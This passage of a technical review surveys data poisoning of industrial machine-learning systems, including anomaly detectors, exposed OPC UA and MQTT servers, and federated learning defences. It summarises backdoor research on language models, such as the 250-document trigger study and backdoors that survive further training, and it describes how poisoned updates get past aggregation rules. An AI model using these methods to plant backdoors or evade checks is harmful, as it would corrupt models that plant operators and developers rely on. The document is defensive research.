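Sampling of the training data cannot alone explain the pattern. To save computing time, Ozbek and colleagues fitted the local outlier factor, nearest neighbours and angle-based detection to samples of 50,000 records, but they did the same for the one-class support vector machine and the minimum covariance determinant, which lost much less.

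The way the team split the data may have exaggerated this effect. For every detector except the sequence autoencoder, they assigned records to training and testing at random, so two readings taken a second apart could be in different sets. The misfiled attack records were therefore often near-copies of the attack records in the test set. This would especially hurt detectors that rely on close neighbours. The random split may also have inflated those detectors' results on clean data, because near-copies of normal test records were in the training set too. The study is good evidence that misfiled recordings of an attack can hide that same attack, but weaker evidence that they would hide a different one.

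Contamination did not lower the isolation forest's score, but the detector missed 42% of attack records even with clean training data, compared with 14% for the local outlier factor. Ozbek and colleagues favour principal component analysis and the one-class support vector machine as a compromise, since both scored reasonably well on clean data, lost little to contamination and trained quickly. Their lowest scores were about 0.77 and 0.75, respectively. Operators with good reason to trust their plant's archive might reasonably prefer one of the more accurate detectors.

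Either recommendation could fail against an attacker who knew which detector the plant used. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, studied a detector of this kind that monitored internet traffic. On clean data it missed 4% of attacks. When they designed the poisoning for that detector, adding an average of 10% to the traffic on the affected links, it missed 24%. Ozbek and colleagues did not optimise their contamination against any detector, and they list this among the study's limits. They also used only one dataset and one size of noise, and they tuned the detectors unevenly, trying 426 configurations of the ordinary autoencoder but leaving most of the older methods at or near their default settings.

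The problem seems to extend beyond water treatment to detecting faults from machine sounds. In *Serial-OE* (2025), every detector tested got worse as faulty sounds entered the supposedly normal training data. The method that declined most trains a separate model for each machine, which its developers think makes it more vulnerable. Giving every pump its own model may therefore reduce the benefit of a large archive for the whole plant.

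### The 250-document study

The best-known evidence against the idea that large datasets dilute bad data comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They tried to plant a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

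The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, where developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

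*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, notes that the International AI Safety Report took this result as a challenge to the idea that larger datasets dilute poison. Dilution still played some role in the study, since a backdoor gradually weakened when Souly and colleagues kept training a poisoned model on clean text alone. They left open whether backdoors planted this way would survive the further training that developers give a model before release. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later found that a backdoor could survive this training when 0.1% of the initial training data was poisoned.

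A backdoor probably survives the addition of clean data because that data does not contradict it. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so training on another billion words of it does little to change how the model responds to the phrase. By contrast, if someone poisoned a model to expect a tank level of 700 mm at all times, ordinary readings would contradict what it had learned.

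Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits, including 500 that had a white patch and the wrong label, "7". The classifier labelled other digits with the patch as 7 only 9.8% of the time. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. Their explanation is that the model could associate the wrong label with either the patch or the digits themselves if it had only the poisoned examples, and that clean examples of the same digits lead it to associate the label with the patch.

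In their language-model experiments, Clarke and colleagues found that the effect needed a minimum number of poisoned examples and that unrelated clean data weakened it. The effect is still a reason for caution in visual inspection, where new images of good parts would be the kind of clean data that strengthens a backdoor. An engineer who trained a test model only on a suspicious batch of images might also find nothing wrong, even though the same batch could create a backdoor once added to the main archive.

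### How far the results apply to industrial models

A plant should count bad records as well as calculate their percentage. Even a contamination rate of 0.001% puts about 315 bad records in a year of readings taken once a second, far more than the five that could mislead the nearest-neighbour detector in the tank example.

The figure of 250 does not apply to plant records. A document in the language-model study averaged 1,680 tokens, or pieces of words, whereas a plant record is a single row of numbers. Many industrial models also train on overlapping windows of records, which complicates the count. With windows of 30 records, one altered reading can appear in 30 training examples. The language models also learned to respond to a trigger, but the misfiled SWaT records contained none.

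Experiments on forecasting models are closer to industrial use, but they do not provide an equivalent number. Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeGuard*, tested defences against backdoors in models that forecast several variables at once. In their main experiments, they poisoned 3% of the time steps and 30% of the variables, so they were not looking for the smallest amount that would work. They found that poison in a few variables is hard to locate, because the unaffected variables dominate any check of a whole record.

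Dilution may protect some industrial models in a way that the language-model results do not capture. The 46 minutes of attack data that did so much damage in the SWaT study made up 1% of a small dataset. In a year of records taken once a second, the same 46 minutes would be less than 0.01%, and reaching 1% would take 88 hours of misfiled attacks. A random sample of 50,000 records from that year would contain about four of the bad ones on average, which might be too few to hide an attack from a nearest-neighbour detector that looks at the fifth-nearest record. A detector trained on the whole archive would have all 2,770 bad records in its training data.

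The SWaT study cannot show whether this reasoning holds in practice, because it kept the clean data fixed, so the number of bad records and their share rose together. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to keep the number of bad records constant while enlarging the clean archive, as Souly and colleagues did for language models. Until somebody does this for industrial detectors, a plant has no good basis for assuming that a larger archive is safer.

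## Open architectures and data from outside the plant

An attacker has to get bad records into a plant's archive, however large it is. The argument that plants are exposed rests on the assumption that open systems let outsiders do this. Whether they do depends on what "open" means, and engineers use the word in at least three ways.

An open standard is a published set of rules for exchanging data. *Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence Architecture for Industry 5.0 Applications* (Rožanec, Novalija and colleagues, 2022) explains that manufacturers need such rules so that equipment from different makers can work together. An attacker can read the standard to learn what a valid message about a tank's level looks like, which saves some guesswork, but this does not give them an account on the plant's server or access to training data.

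An open interface is a connection that other parties can use, such as a server from which a contractor collects pump readings. An outsider can use it to influence a model only if it accepts new values and those values end up in the historian or another source of training data.

A company can also be open by reusing other people's data, models and software. Outsiders then don't need to break in, because the company has asked for their data. If a demand-forecasting model gets all its temperature data from a weather service, a false temperature enters the training data unless somebody checks it. Reuse is the most direct of the three routes, although each outside party can usually change only what it supplies.

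### How OPC UA and MQTT protect data

OPC UA, released in 2008, is a widely used standard for exchanging data between industrial machines. A server on or near the equipment holds nodes, each representing a sensor value, a setting or a function. One node might hold the water level in a tank and another the target level. Programs called clients connect to the server to read the level, change the target or run a function.

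*Easing the Conscience with OPC UA* (Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues, 2020) describes how a client connects to a server in two stages. The client and server first open a channel. Depending on the settings, they sign their messages, sign and encrypt them, or do neither. Signing lets the receiver detect any alteration. The client then logs in with a password, a certificate or a token, unless the server accepts anonymous users. The server can set separate permissions for each node, so a contractor could read the tank's level but not change the target.

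Germany's Federal Office for Information Security examined this design and judged it secure. However, someone at the plant or its supplier has to choose the settings, and one option is to use no protection.

MQTT is a simpler protocol, common in small connected devices. A device publishes each message under a named topic to a central server, the broker, which passes it to every program subscribed to that topic. The tank's sensor might publish the tank's level once a second to a topic that the operator's screen and the historian subscribe to. A broker can require a password, limit which topics a client may publish to, and encrypt the connection with TLS, the protocol that also protects websites.

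MQTT's designers put efficiency ahead of security, according to *Experimental Evaluation of MQTT Authentication Mechanisms* (2026). Shadowserver's *Open MQTT Report* adds that even a broker with a password can leak data if the connection is unencrypted. A standard MQTT message also does not identify the device that published it. If the broker lets anyone publish to the tank's topic, the historian will store a stranger's 700 mm reading just as it stores the sensor's 612 mm reading. Signed records would help distinguish the sensor's readings from a stranger's.

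### What internet scans have found

In 2020, Dahlmanns and colleagues scanned the internet for OPC UA servers every week for seven months. In the last scan, on 30 August, they found 1,114 servers, excluding those that only list the addresses of others. Of these, 92% had at least one weakness in their security settings, and about a quarter offered neither signing nor encryption.

The team accessed 493 of the servers anonymously. They identified 295 as production systems and 42 as test systems, and could not classify the rest. A third of the 493, or about 160 servers (15% of the total), allowed anonymous users to write to more than a tenth of their nodes. One writable node was named "rSetFillLevel". The researchers did not write to any nodes, so they did not test what would have happened.

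Write access to a node is not always enough to poison a model. If the node holds a measurement, the controller may replace a false value with the next real reading before the historian records it. A false set point for a tank's level could last much longer. It would change the real level, and the historian would then record accurate readings of a process that someone had tampered with.

Reused certificates were another weakness. Dahlmanns and colleagues found the same certificate on 385 devices in 24 separately run networks. Devices that share a certificate also share its private key, so anyone who extracted the key from one device could probably impersonate the other 384, and a data historian would accept the false readings as genuine. The manufacturer said that distributors or operators had not read or understood the manual. It wrote to its customers in June 2020, but three months later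 the researchers saw no change.

That scan is more than six years old, and two later ones give conflicting evidence about whether things have improved. *Towards identifying neglected, obsolete, and abandoned IoT and OT devices* (Yaben, Lundsgaard and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-week scan. *OPC UA Exposure Snapshot* (Pinto) reports on a year of scanning by the security company Bitsight.

| Scan | When | OPC UA servers | Share open without a trusted login |
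|---|---|---|---|
| Dahlmanns and colleagues | 30 August 2020 | 1,114 | 44% |
| Yaben and colleagues | December 2023 | 1,797 | 9.9% |
| Pinto | June 2024 to June 2025 | 14,220 | 51.7% |

The middle figure includes 53 servers that accepted a certificate the researchers had made themselves. Without those servers, the share open to anonymous users was 7%. The totals probably differ partly because Pinto counted every device seen during a year.

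Some of the "servers" may also be honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) warns that scanners sometimes mistake these for real equipment. Yaben and colleagues filtered out some honeypots. Pinto suspects that many of the 804 devices running two open-source libraries were honeypots or research systems. But removing all 804 would lower Pinto's share only to about 49%, so they cannot explain the gap. Such counts can differ widely, as the title of Cheek's (2026) analysis of exposed British equipment, *427 or 4 Devices?*, suggests.

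Neither later scan measured write access, which matters most for poisoning. Yaben and colleagues disconnected as soon as they logged in, and Pinto reports only that anonymous users could read data. The 2020 figure of 15% is therefore the only one of the three that covers write access, and it is too old to describe today's servers. Overall exposure does not seem to be falling much, since *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026) describes the number of exposed industrial systems in 2025 as flat.

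Pinto's most useful finding for anyone investigating bad training data is that few OPC UA servers open to anonymous users reported recording logins and configuration changes. Of the 7,358 such servers, 61% reported that this function was off, 5% reported that it was on, and the rest did not report a setting. If somebody changed a value on one of these servers, its owner might have no record of who had connected.

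Yaben and colleagues found 491,794 MQTT brokers, 86% of which accepted an anonymous connection. Every topic the team could see concerned the broker's own status, such as its software version, which suggests that topics carrying device readings required a login. However, the scan collected at most 50 topic names per broker, so it could have missed some. Many of the brokers probably had nothing to do with industry.

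Encryption is rare. Tagliaro (2024) found that 0.16% of servers using the messaging protocols MQTT or XMPP used TLS. *Missed Opportunities* (2022) surveyed ten industrial protocols that can use TLS. According to Yaben and colleagues, under 7% of the nearly one million devices in that survey were secured. Without TLS or another form of protection, someone who controls part of the network between a sensor and the historian could alter readings in transit.

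These percentages describe only equipment exposed to the internet, which the big manufacturers advise against. Internet scans cannot reach servers on a plant's internal network, where OPC UA servers are supposed to be. Plants that keep their servers off the internet may also configure them more carefully.

### Trust inside a model factory

An attacker who gets inside a plant's network finds components that trust one another. Maggi and Pogliani studied this for Trend Micro and Politecnico di Milano in *Attacks on Smart Manufacturing Systems*. They used a €250,000 teaching and research line that makes toy mobile phones. Each of its seven stations has a PLC and an operator's screen, and a manufacturing execution system turns orders into instructions for the stations.

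Maggi and Pogliani assumed that the attacker already controlled some part of the system and asked what else that would put at risk. They demonstrated five attacks, three of which bear on data:

- **Add-ins.** Some makers of industrial software distribute extensions through online stores. A malicious extension had full control of the engineering workstation that ran it, and could change the programs that engineers later loaded onto machines.
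- **Custom devices.** Engineers build small computers into production lines and program them with other people's software libraries. They had no easy way to check that a library was authentic and unaltered.
- **Production data.** The manufacturing execution system trusted its database. A slight change to a record could lead the line to damage its products, unless the system's designers had added specific safeguards.

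None of the five attacks involved a machine-learning model, but the same components produce training data. A custom device may report temperatures to the historian, and the production database may determine which recipe a quality model associates with each batch. An attacker who could damage a product by editing that database could also mislabel a year of production records, with no visible effect until someone trained a model on them.

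The study also shows that it is hard to say who counts as an outsider. Consultants often write machine programs on their own computers, which a plant's IT staff may not control, and bring the programs in on portable media. In a survey of 20 practitioners and experts, 45% said their factory used custom devices, and only a minority of those had a process for assessing the risks. The sample is too small to reveal much about industry in general.

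Maggi and Pogliani considered remote entry relatively unlikely at the time. The experts they interviewed said that factories commonly isolate their production networks.

### Supplier records, weather and news

A supplier can influence a customer's model without touching the customer's network. Suppose a manufacturer trains an inspection model on the measurements that suppliers send with each batch of bearings. Each supplier controls its own records. If ten suppliers make the same bearing, the model also trains on records from the other nine, which can contradict false ones. If there is only one supplier, it controls all the training data on that bearing. Signed records would show only that the numbers came from the supplier, so the customer would still have to measure a sample of bearings itself.

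Weather feeds matter to power companies because heating and cooling account for much of electricity demand. Forecasters usually get temperatures from commercial weather services, according to *Exploring Physical-Based Constraints in Short-Term Load Forecasting* (2022). They also use inputs that are hard to falsify, such as the day of the week.

Much of the research on weather feeds concerns evasion. In *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019), the simulated attacker makes small changes to the temperatures fed to a trained model, without knowing the model's parameters. A review by Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024), *Data Poisoning*, reports that an error of even one degree can throw a forecast off badly. A utility may then start generators it does not need if the forecast is too high, or have to cut customers off if it is too low.

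In at least one experiment, researchers tampered with temperature data before training. Liang, He and Chen (2019), in *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting*, corrupted a forecasting model even though software was checking the data for outliers. According to Agah and colleagues, the team altered the demand records, the temperature records or both, and the forecasts were vulnerable in all three cases. The team's data came from a public forecasting competition held in 2012. The experiment shows that a model can learn from false temperatures, but the researchers did not have to get them into a utility's archive through a live feed.

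Whether that would work depends on how the utility builds its archive. If it stores each temperature as it arrives and later retrains on the stored values, a week of false temperatures will stay in the training data. If it downloads a fresh historical record before each training run, tampering with the live feed will not affect the training data, and an attacker would have to corrupt the weather service's own history. In either case the utility could compare the temperatures with those from a second service, a check it cannot make on a supplier's unique parts.

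Agah and colleagues found far less research on poisoning in power grids than on evasion, which they attribute to a common assumption that training is secure. That assumption is reasonable for a model that a utility trains once on carefully checked records, but much less so for one that regularly retrains on temperature data from another company.

News is an even more open source, because anyone can publish a false story. Rožanec and colleagues describe a system that recommends news stories to logistics staff to alert them to events that might change demand. In this system, a person reads the story and decides what to do about it, a safeguard that an automatic temperature feed lacks.

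### Data spaces, public datasets and pre-trained models

An industrial data space, such as the car industry's Catena-X, lets companies exchange data under common rules, usually without putting it all in one central database. Data spaces typically let data owners set conditions on the use of their data. They also verify members' identities, which keeps strangers out and makes it easier to trace a bad dataset to the company that shared it. But a legitimate member can still have a dirty sensor or an intruder in its historian, and its partners would receive the resulting data from a source they trust. One contaminated dataset could then affect models at several companies.

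Public datasets usually come with even fewer assurances, because the people who download them may have no relationship with whoever made or hosts them, but many people examine them. For example, the faulty first half-hour of the SWaT recording is now public knowledge. If the dataset had been private, a second person might never have examined it.

A plant generally cannot inspect the data used to train a pre-trained model. Engineers often take a general image model and train it further on pictures of their own products, and they may assume that this removes anything harmful it learned before. The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' language models survived later training, which is a reason to doubt that assumption, although the same may not hold for a small model of pump vibrations.

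### Poisoned training data for chip layouts

The most detailed experiment on a shared industrial dataset comes from chip design. Before a factory makes a chip, designers search the chip's layout for hotspots, places where the printing process is likely to leave a short circuit or a broken connection. Simulating the process finds hotspots reliably but slowly, so researchers have trained neural networks to find them faster.

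In *Poisoning the (Data) Well in ML-Based CAD* (2020), Liu, Tan and colleagues tested what a dishonest designer could do to such a network. The designer could contribute layouts to the company's training data but could not change the labels or the training process. The clean training set held 177,218 small square sections of layout, each labelled by simulation. The team added 7,586 poisoned sections, about 4.3% of the clean total. Each was a sound piece of layout with a small extra metal shape.

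The network learned to treat the shape as a sign that a layout was sound. The original network had caught 95% of hotspots on clean data. The poisoned network performed normally on ordinary layouts but missed 97% of hotspots that contained the shape. Every label in the training data was correct, so a company that repeated all the simulations to check the labels would have found no errors.

The same team's longer study, *Training Data Poisoning in ML-CAD* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2020), varied the amount of poison. The effect was negligible when the poisoned sections equalled 0.05% of the clean data, or about 90 sections, but the attack worked almost every time at 3%, or about 5,300. Like the SWaT study, it kept the amount of clean data fixed, so it cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share.

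The longer study also tested a defence. The team divided the training data as if it had come from three design groups, one of them compromised, and trained a separate network on each group's data. The three networks then voted on every section. The defence cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to between 7% and 15%, with little loss of accuracy on clean layouts.

The poisoned network almost always votes that a marked hotspot is sound, so both clean networks have to catch it. If each catches 95% and their mistakes are independent, they will both catch it about 90% of the time, which is roughly consistent with the remaining failures. The defence also depends on knowing which group supplied which data, and it fails if two of the three groups are compromised. A manufacturer with several suppliers of the same part could try a similar defence if each supplier's records were enough to train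 a useful model.

The experiment is a fair model of an insider who contributes to a shared archive. Liu and colleagues add that the creator or host of a public dataset could poison it in the same way. An outsider would find the rest of the attack harder, because someone must later put the metal shape into a defective layout. The layouts came from an open-source design and freely available process rules, so the study does not show how a chip company's own checks would have performed.

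### Closed systems and shared scrutiny

A plant that shuts out every outside party can still be attacked. Stuxnet reached centrifuge controllers that had no internet connection. Maggi and Pogliani cite ransomware that halted production at a large semiconductor factory in 2018 as a case of malware spreading from office computers to production equipment. They also found that people treated isolated factory systems as though nobody could compromise them. Staff who believe that have little reason to check the data from those systems.

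Openness also helps defenders. Because OPC UA is public, a government agency could analyse its design, and university researchers could write software to find badly configured servers and warn the owners. Outsiders could not easily do the same for users of a protocol that a company keeps secret. Yaben and colleagues notified 30 organisations and internet providers in Denmark. Only five had replied by publication, but some of those had not known that their equipment was online.

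Companies can also share the work of securing a common standard. The OPC Foundation's *Security* page lists a February 2026 CISA paper, to which the foundation contributed, on why plants struggle to adopt secure communication. It also lists joint guidance from an industry group, dated April, on deploying industrial protocols safely. But a public protocol can still be insecure. Modbus, a much older public protocol still common in industrial equipment, has no built-in way to verify who is sending a message.

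On balance, the second premise of the argument for exposure is too broad. Open standards do not let outsiders write to a plant's training data, and they probably make that data easier to protect. A badly configured interface can let outsiders in, but no current scan shows how often such interfaces let them change anything. The premise is strongest for data and models that a plant deliberately takes from others.

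### The EU Data Act

Under the EU Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, a business that owns or leases a connected machine can obtain the data the machine generates from whoever holds it, often the manufacturer. It can also have the data sent to another company, such as an independent repair firm. The holder has to provide data of the same quality as the data it has itself, along with the information needed to interpret it. This should make it harder for the holder to remove warnings about doubtful values before sharing the readings.

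These are rights to receive data and do not entitle the repair firm to change values on the machine, in the manufacturer's database or in the plant's historian. A manufacturer that complies by offering a read-only export gives nobody a new way to change those values. A manufacturer that instead gives the repair firm access to an existing interface could accidentally do so if the interface also accepts commands.

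The Act may still affect training data indirectly. A repair firm that receives data from 50 factories can train a maintenance model on all of it and sell the model back to them. Each factory's predictions would then depend on records from the 49 others and on how well the repair firm protects its copy. Someone who altered that copy could change the predictions at all 50 factories without access to any factory's historian.

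## Distributed components that train a shared model

Federated learning would let the 50 factories share a maintenance model without giving the repair firm a copy of their records. Each factory trains the model on its own records and sends in only the resulting changes, which nobody outside the factory can check against those records.

### Components that send data and components that train

Most components in a plant only send data. For example, a tank's level sensor reports 612 mm, and the software that receives this value can compare it with the pump's flow or the previous reading. Someone who controls the sensor can falsify one column of the training data, but the false values stay in the archive, where an engineer may later find them.

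Chigullapally and colleagues describe three layers of computing. Edge devices process data next to the machines, cloud servers far away store and analyse large amounts of it, and fog computers between the two handle work that cannot wait for the cloud. Pakmehr and colleagues point out that a smart grid can keep sensitive data on its edge devices, but its operators must then protect those devices from anyone who can physically reach them.

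An edge device that averages readings before passing them on can hide a false value in the average. Updates from a device that trains a model are even harder to check, because they contain thousands of parameter changes, none of which corresponds to a reading. Each new training site also gives another organisation influence over the whole model, whereas a new sensor affects only one column of data.

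### One round of federated learning

Suppose five water utilities want to train a shared anomaly detector. A coordinator, perhaps an equipment maker or an industry body, runs the training in rounds:

1. The coordinator sends the current model to every site.
2. Each site trains the model briefly on its own records.
3. Each site subtracts the old parameters from the new ones and sends back the difference, called its update.
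4. The coordinator averages the updates and adds the result to the model.

The standard method, federated averaging, gives more weight to sites with more data. If *w_t* is the model's parameters in round *t*, *δ_k* is the update from site *k*, *n_k* is the number of records at that site and *N* is the total number of records, the new model is:

w_{t+1} = w_t + Σ_k (n_k / N) δ_k

If the five utilities have equally large archives, each has a weight of 0.2. If one has four times as many records as each of the others, its weight is 0.5, so it has as much influence as the other four combined.

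The coordinator usually has to trust each site's figure for *n_k*, the amount of data it holds. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) note in *Back to the Drawing Board* that the server can see neither a site's data nor how much of it there is. A corrupted site could therefore gain influence by overstating how much data it has. A cap on each site's weight would limit this, but it would also reduce the influence of a utility that really does have more data.

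### What the coordinator cannot see

Plants have good reasons not to share their records. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) mentions commercial secrecy and EU cybersecurity rules for critical infrastructure. Without federated learning, many of these plants would probably have to train models alone, on a narrow range of conditions and very few recorded attacks.

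A coordinator that never sees a site's records cannot tell what the site has learned from. Suppose one utility's archive contains an attack that somebody has labelled as normal operation. The utility trains on it in good faith and sends an update of ordinary size. If the coordinator had the records, an engineer could compare them with the alarm logs, but the update alone can't be checked this way. *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2025) attributes federated learning's exposure to poisoning to this limited view of local data and training.

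Some systems also hide the individual updates, since an update can reveal something about the records used to compute it. With secure aggregation, sites mask their updates so that the coordinator can recover only the total. This improves confidentiality, but the coordinator can no longer compare updates from different sites, and Nijsse and colleagues warn that the masking can hide poisoned updates.

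An attacker who controls a site's training software can send any update, while one who can only edit the site's historian is limited to updates that training on some set of records would produce. Device attestation lets a machine prove what software it is running. This can help against tampered software, but it does not show that the data is true. A site running the right software can still send a bad update if an attacker has compromised its sensors.

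### Five sites and one bad update

The coordinator can still compare the updates with one another, unless secure aggregation hides them. Suppose four honest utilities send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 for one of the model's parameters, and a corrupted fifth sends −9. With equal weights, the average is:

(1.0 + 1.1 + 0.9 + 1.0 − 9) / 5 = −1.0

The four honest sites' updates would each have raised the parameter by about 1, but it fell by about 1.

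Researchers have developed robust aggregation rules to replace the average. One is the median, the middle value when the updates are in order, which is 1.0 here. Another is the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Here it drops 1.1 and −9, leaving an average of about 0.97. Both results are close to what the honest sites would have produced alone.

Suppose instead that the fifth utility is honest but has unusual pumps, and its update is 3.0. The plain average is 1.4, so the model learns something from the unusual pumps. The median is still 1.0, as it was with the corrupted site, and the trimmed mean is about 1.03, so both methods suppress an honest update. If the other utilities later buy the same pumps, the shared detector will have learned little about them.

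A third rule, Krum, looks at whole updates instead of single parameters. It gives each site a score based on how far its update lies from its nearest neighbours, and then uses only the update with the lowest score. If there are *n* sites and the coordinator expects up to *f* of them to be bad, the score of site *k* is:

s_k = sum of ‖δ_k − δ_j‖² over the n − f − 2 sites j closest to k

With five sites and one expected to be bad, Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. An honest update of 1.0 has one neighbour at exactly 1.0 and another 0.1 away, so it scores 0.01. The update of −9 scores about 198. Krum therefore uses 1.0 and discards the other four updates. The update of 3.0 from the utility with unusual pumps scores 7.61, so Krum would discard it too.

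### How many bad sites each rule tolerates

Each rule can tolerate a limited number of bad sites. Below that limit, bad sites can shift the result somewhat, but not by an arbitrary amount.

| Rule | Limit | Out of 5 sites | Out of 10 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | None | 0 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping 20% at each end | The number dropped at each end | 1 | 2 |
| Krum | n must be at least 2f + 3 | 1 | 3 |
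| Median | Fewer than half | 2 | 4 |

If two of the five utilities send −9 and the others send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the median is 0.9, a value from an honest utility. The trimmed mean drops only one of the two bad updates and falls to about −2.4. If three utilities send −9, the median is also −9, and no rule that relies on an honest majority can help.

These limits depend on the coordinator estimating the number of bad sites in advance, which determines how many values to trim or which *f* to use in Krum. They also depend on the honest sites resembling one another. Nijsse and colleagues argue that industrial sites often do not, since plants differ in their equipment, set points and daily cycles. When honest updates vary widely, a harmful update can go unnoticed, and an honest site with rare machines can be mistaken for a bad one.

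Discarding updates can reduce accuracy even without an attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the rules on a standard image-recognition task, with training data spread unevenly over 1,000 participants. Plain averaging and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6% accuracy, the median reached 84.2%, and Krum reached only 46.9%. Multi-Krum, a variant that averages several of the selected updates, reached 86.2%.

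### Aircraft engines at four and six sites

Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) tested these rules on a predictive-maintenance model in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*. They used C-MAPSS, a NASA simulation of jet engines wearing out, and divided 200 engines equally among four simulated operators. Two operators had engines with one type of fault, and the other two had engines with two types. The model estimated how many operating cycles an engine had left and flagged engines within 30 cycles of failure.

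In one test, a corrupted operator tried to plant a backdoor that would make engines close to failure look healthy whenever a certain sensor pattern appeared. In another, two operators sent updates that pushed the model in the wrong direction. The team then repeated the tests with the same engines split among six operators. The table gives averages over five runs. "Error" is the typical error in estimated remaining life, in cycles, and "backdoor" is the share of imminent failures that the model missed when the pattern was present.

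| Sites | Corrupted | Measure | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | Error | 16.6 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 18.7 |
| 4 | 1 | Backdoor | 94.9% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 2 | Error | 84.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 24.0 |
| 6 | 0 | Error | 16.5 | 16.7 | 16.4 | 18.4 |
| 6 | 1 | Backdoor | 45.8% | 18.2% | 11.6% | 3.4% |
| 6 | 2 | Error | 84.0 | 84.0 | 37.3 | 20.6 |

With plain averaging, one corrupted operator in four was enough to make the model miss nearly all the marked failures. The model's error on ordinary engines rose only from 16.6 to 16.9 cycles, so the operators would not have noticed the attack by checking accuracy. Adding two more honest operators halved the backdoor's success without any defence, which is some evidence that dilution works across sites.

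Krum gave the best protection in every test, but two of its results look better than they should. Its guarantee requires at least five sites to tolerate one corrupted site, so it does not cover any of the four-site results. The two corrupted operators in the four-site test also did not coordinate the content of their updates. With four sites, Krum scores each update by its distance from a single neighbour. Two matching false updates would be at distance zero from each other, so Krum would probably have chosen one of them. The drop in error from 84 to 24 is therefore weak evidence that Krum would protect against operators who do coordinate.

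There was also no sign that joining the federation helped any operator when it used Krum. With all four operators honest, the shared model's error was 18.7 cycles, while operators who trained alone averaged 17.9 on the same test engines, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Krum keeps one operator's update per round, so the shared model depends heavily on which operator it selects. When one operator sent reversed updates, the error stayed near 19 cycles in four of the five runs. In the other run, Krum settled on an honest operator whose update suited the rest badly, and the error was about 41 cycles.

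Mitra and colleagues also tried sharing only part of the model. Each operator kept its own final layers private, which turn the shared layers' output into a prediction, so that an operator with unusual engines could retain what it had learned about them. When all operators were honest, the error fell to 15.0 cycles, but the team tested each operator's version only on its own type of engine, which makes the result look better than it is. Private layers did not reliably stop the backdoor, because the corrupted operator had altered the shared layers. At the honest operators, the model still missed 63% of marked failures on average, and between 14% and 100% in individual runs. Applying Krum to the shared layers cut the average to 2.8% but raised the error under attack from 15.8 to 17.6 cycles.

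The attacker in these tests did not try to evade Krum. Mitra and colleagues cite other research where attackers who adapted to such defences planted backdoors with up to 97% success. On a harder version of the engine data, with six operating conditions instead of one, even the simple backdoor succeeded against Krum 16.1% of the time.

### Water treatment at ten sites

Nijsse and colleagues ran a similar experiment with an anomaly detector for water treatment. They divided part of SWaT's normal recording into ten slices and treated each as a separate site. They corrupted three sites, where a quarter of the records were attacks labelled as normal operation. With plain averaging, the detector's recall on the targeted attacks fell by an average of 11.7 percentage points across the 20 runs. The overall F1-score did not fall in the team's comparison of plain averaging under different kinds of false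 data.

In a smaller comparison, with three runs per condition, the team tested seven aggregation rules against four kinds of false data. On the targeted attacks, recall fell by 6.0 to 8.6 points with plain averaging, 4.2 to 6.2 with the median, and up to 5.3 with the trimmed mean. The trimmed mean was unlikely to work well because the team set it to drop only two updates at each end when there were three bad sites.

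Krum rejected every poisoned update but still lost 9.2 points, more than plain averaging lost when it included the poisoned updates. Nijsse and colleagues attribute this to Krum using only one site's update each round. The loss is striking because the ten "sites" were probably far more alike than ten real utilities would be. Each consisted of about six and a half hours of data from one week at the same plant, SWaT.

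FLTrust was the most effective of the seven rules against false data, losing 1.4 to 2.0 points. It gives more weight to updates that point in the same direction as one the coordinator computes from its own clean records. A coordinator with a good sample of trusted plant data could use it, but many may have joined a federation because they lacked that data.

*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* (2026) simulates microgrids, which are small local grids that can disconnect from the main network. In the simulation, plain averaging failed badly under poisoning. The median and trimmed mean helped catch more attacks on the larger of two test grids, but they also produced more false alarms, which could make a microgrid disconnect unnecessarily.

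### Checking data without seeing it

Nijsse and colleagues proposed a way for the coordinator to check a site's data without receiving it. Each site tests whether its training records follow physical rules, such as that water flows when a pump is on, or that a tank's level changes by the amount the flow meters imply. If more than 1% of the records break a rule, the coordinator leaves that site out of the round. The site uses a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show, without revealing any readings, that a random sample of its records passes. A proof covering 32 records out of 1,024 took 12 seconds to produce on an ordinary computer.

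The check rejected none of the ten honest SWaT sites. When corrupted sites adjusted their data to satisfy the rules, 38 of 60 batches passed, but the adjustments weakened the attack. The check also excluded some of the sites that could not adjust their data enough. Together, these two effects recovered 78% of the lost recall, averaged over five aggregation rules (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%).

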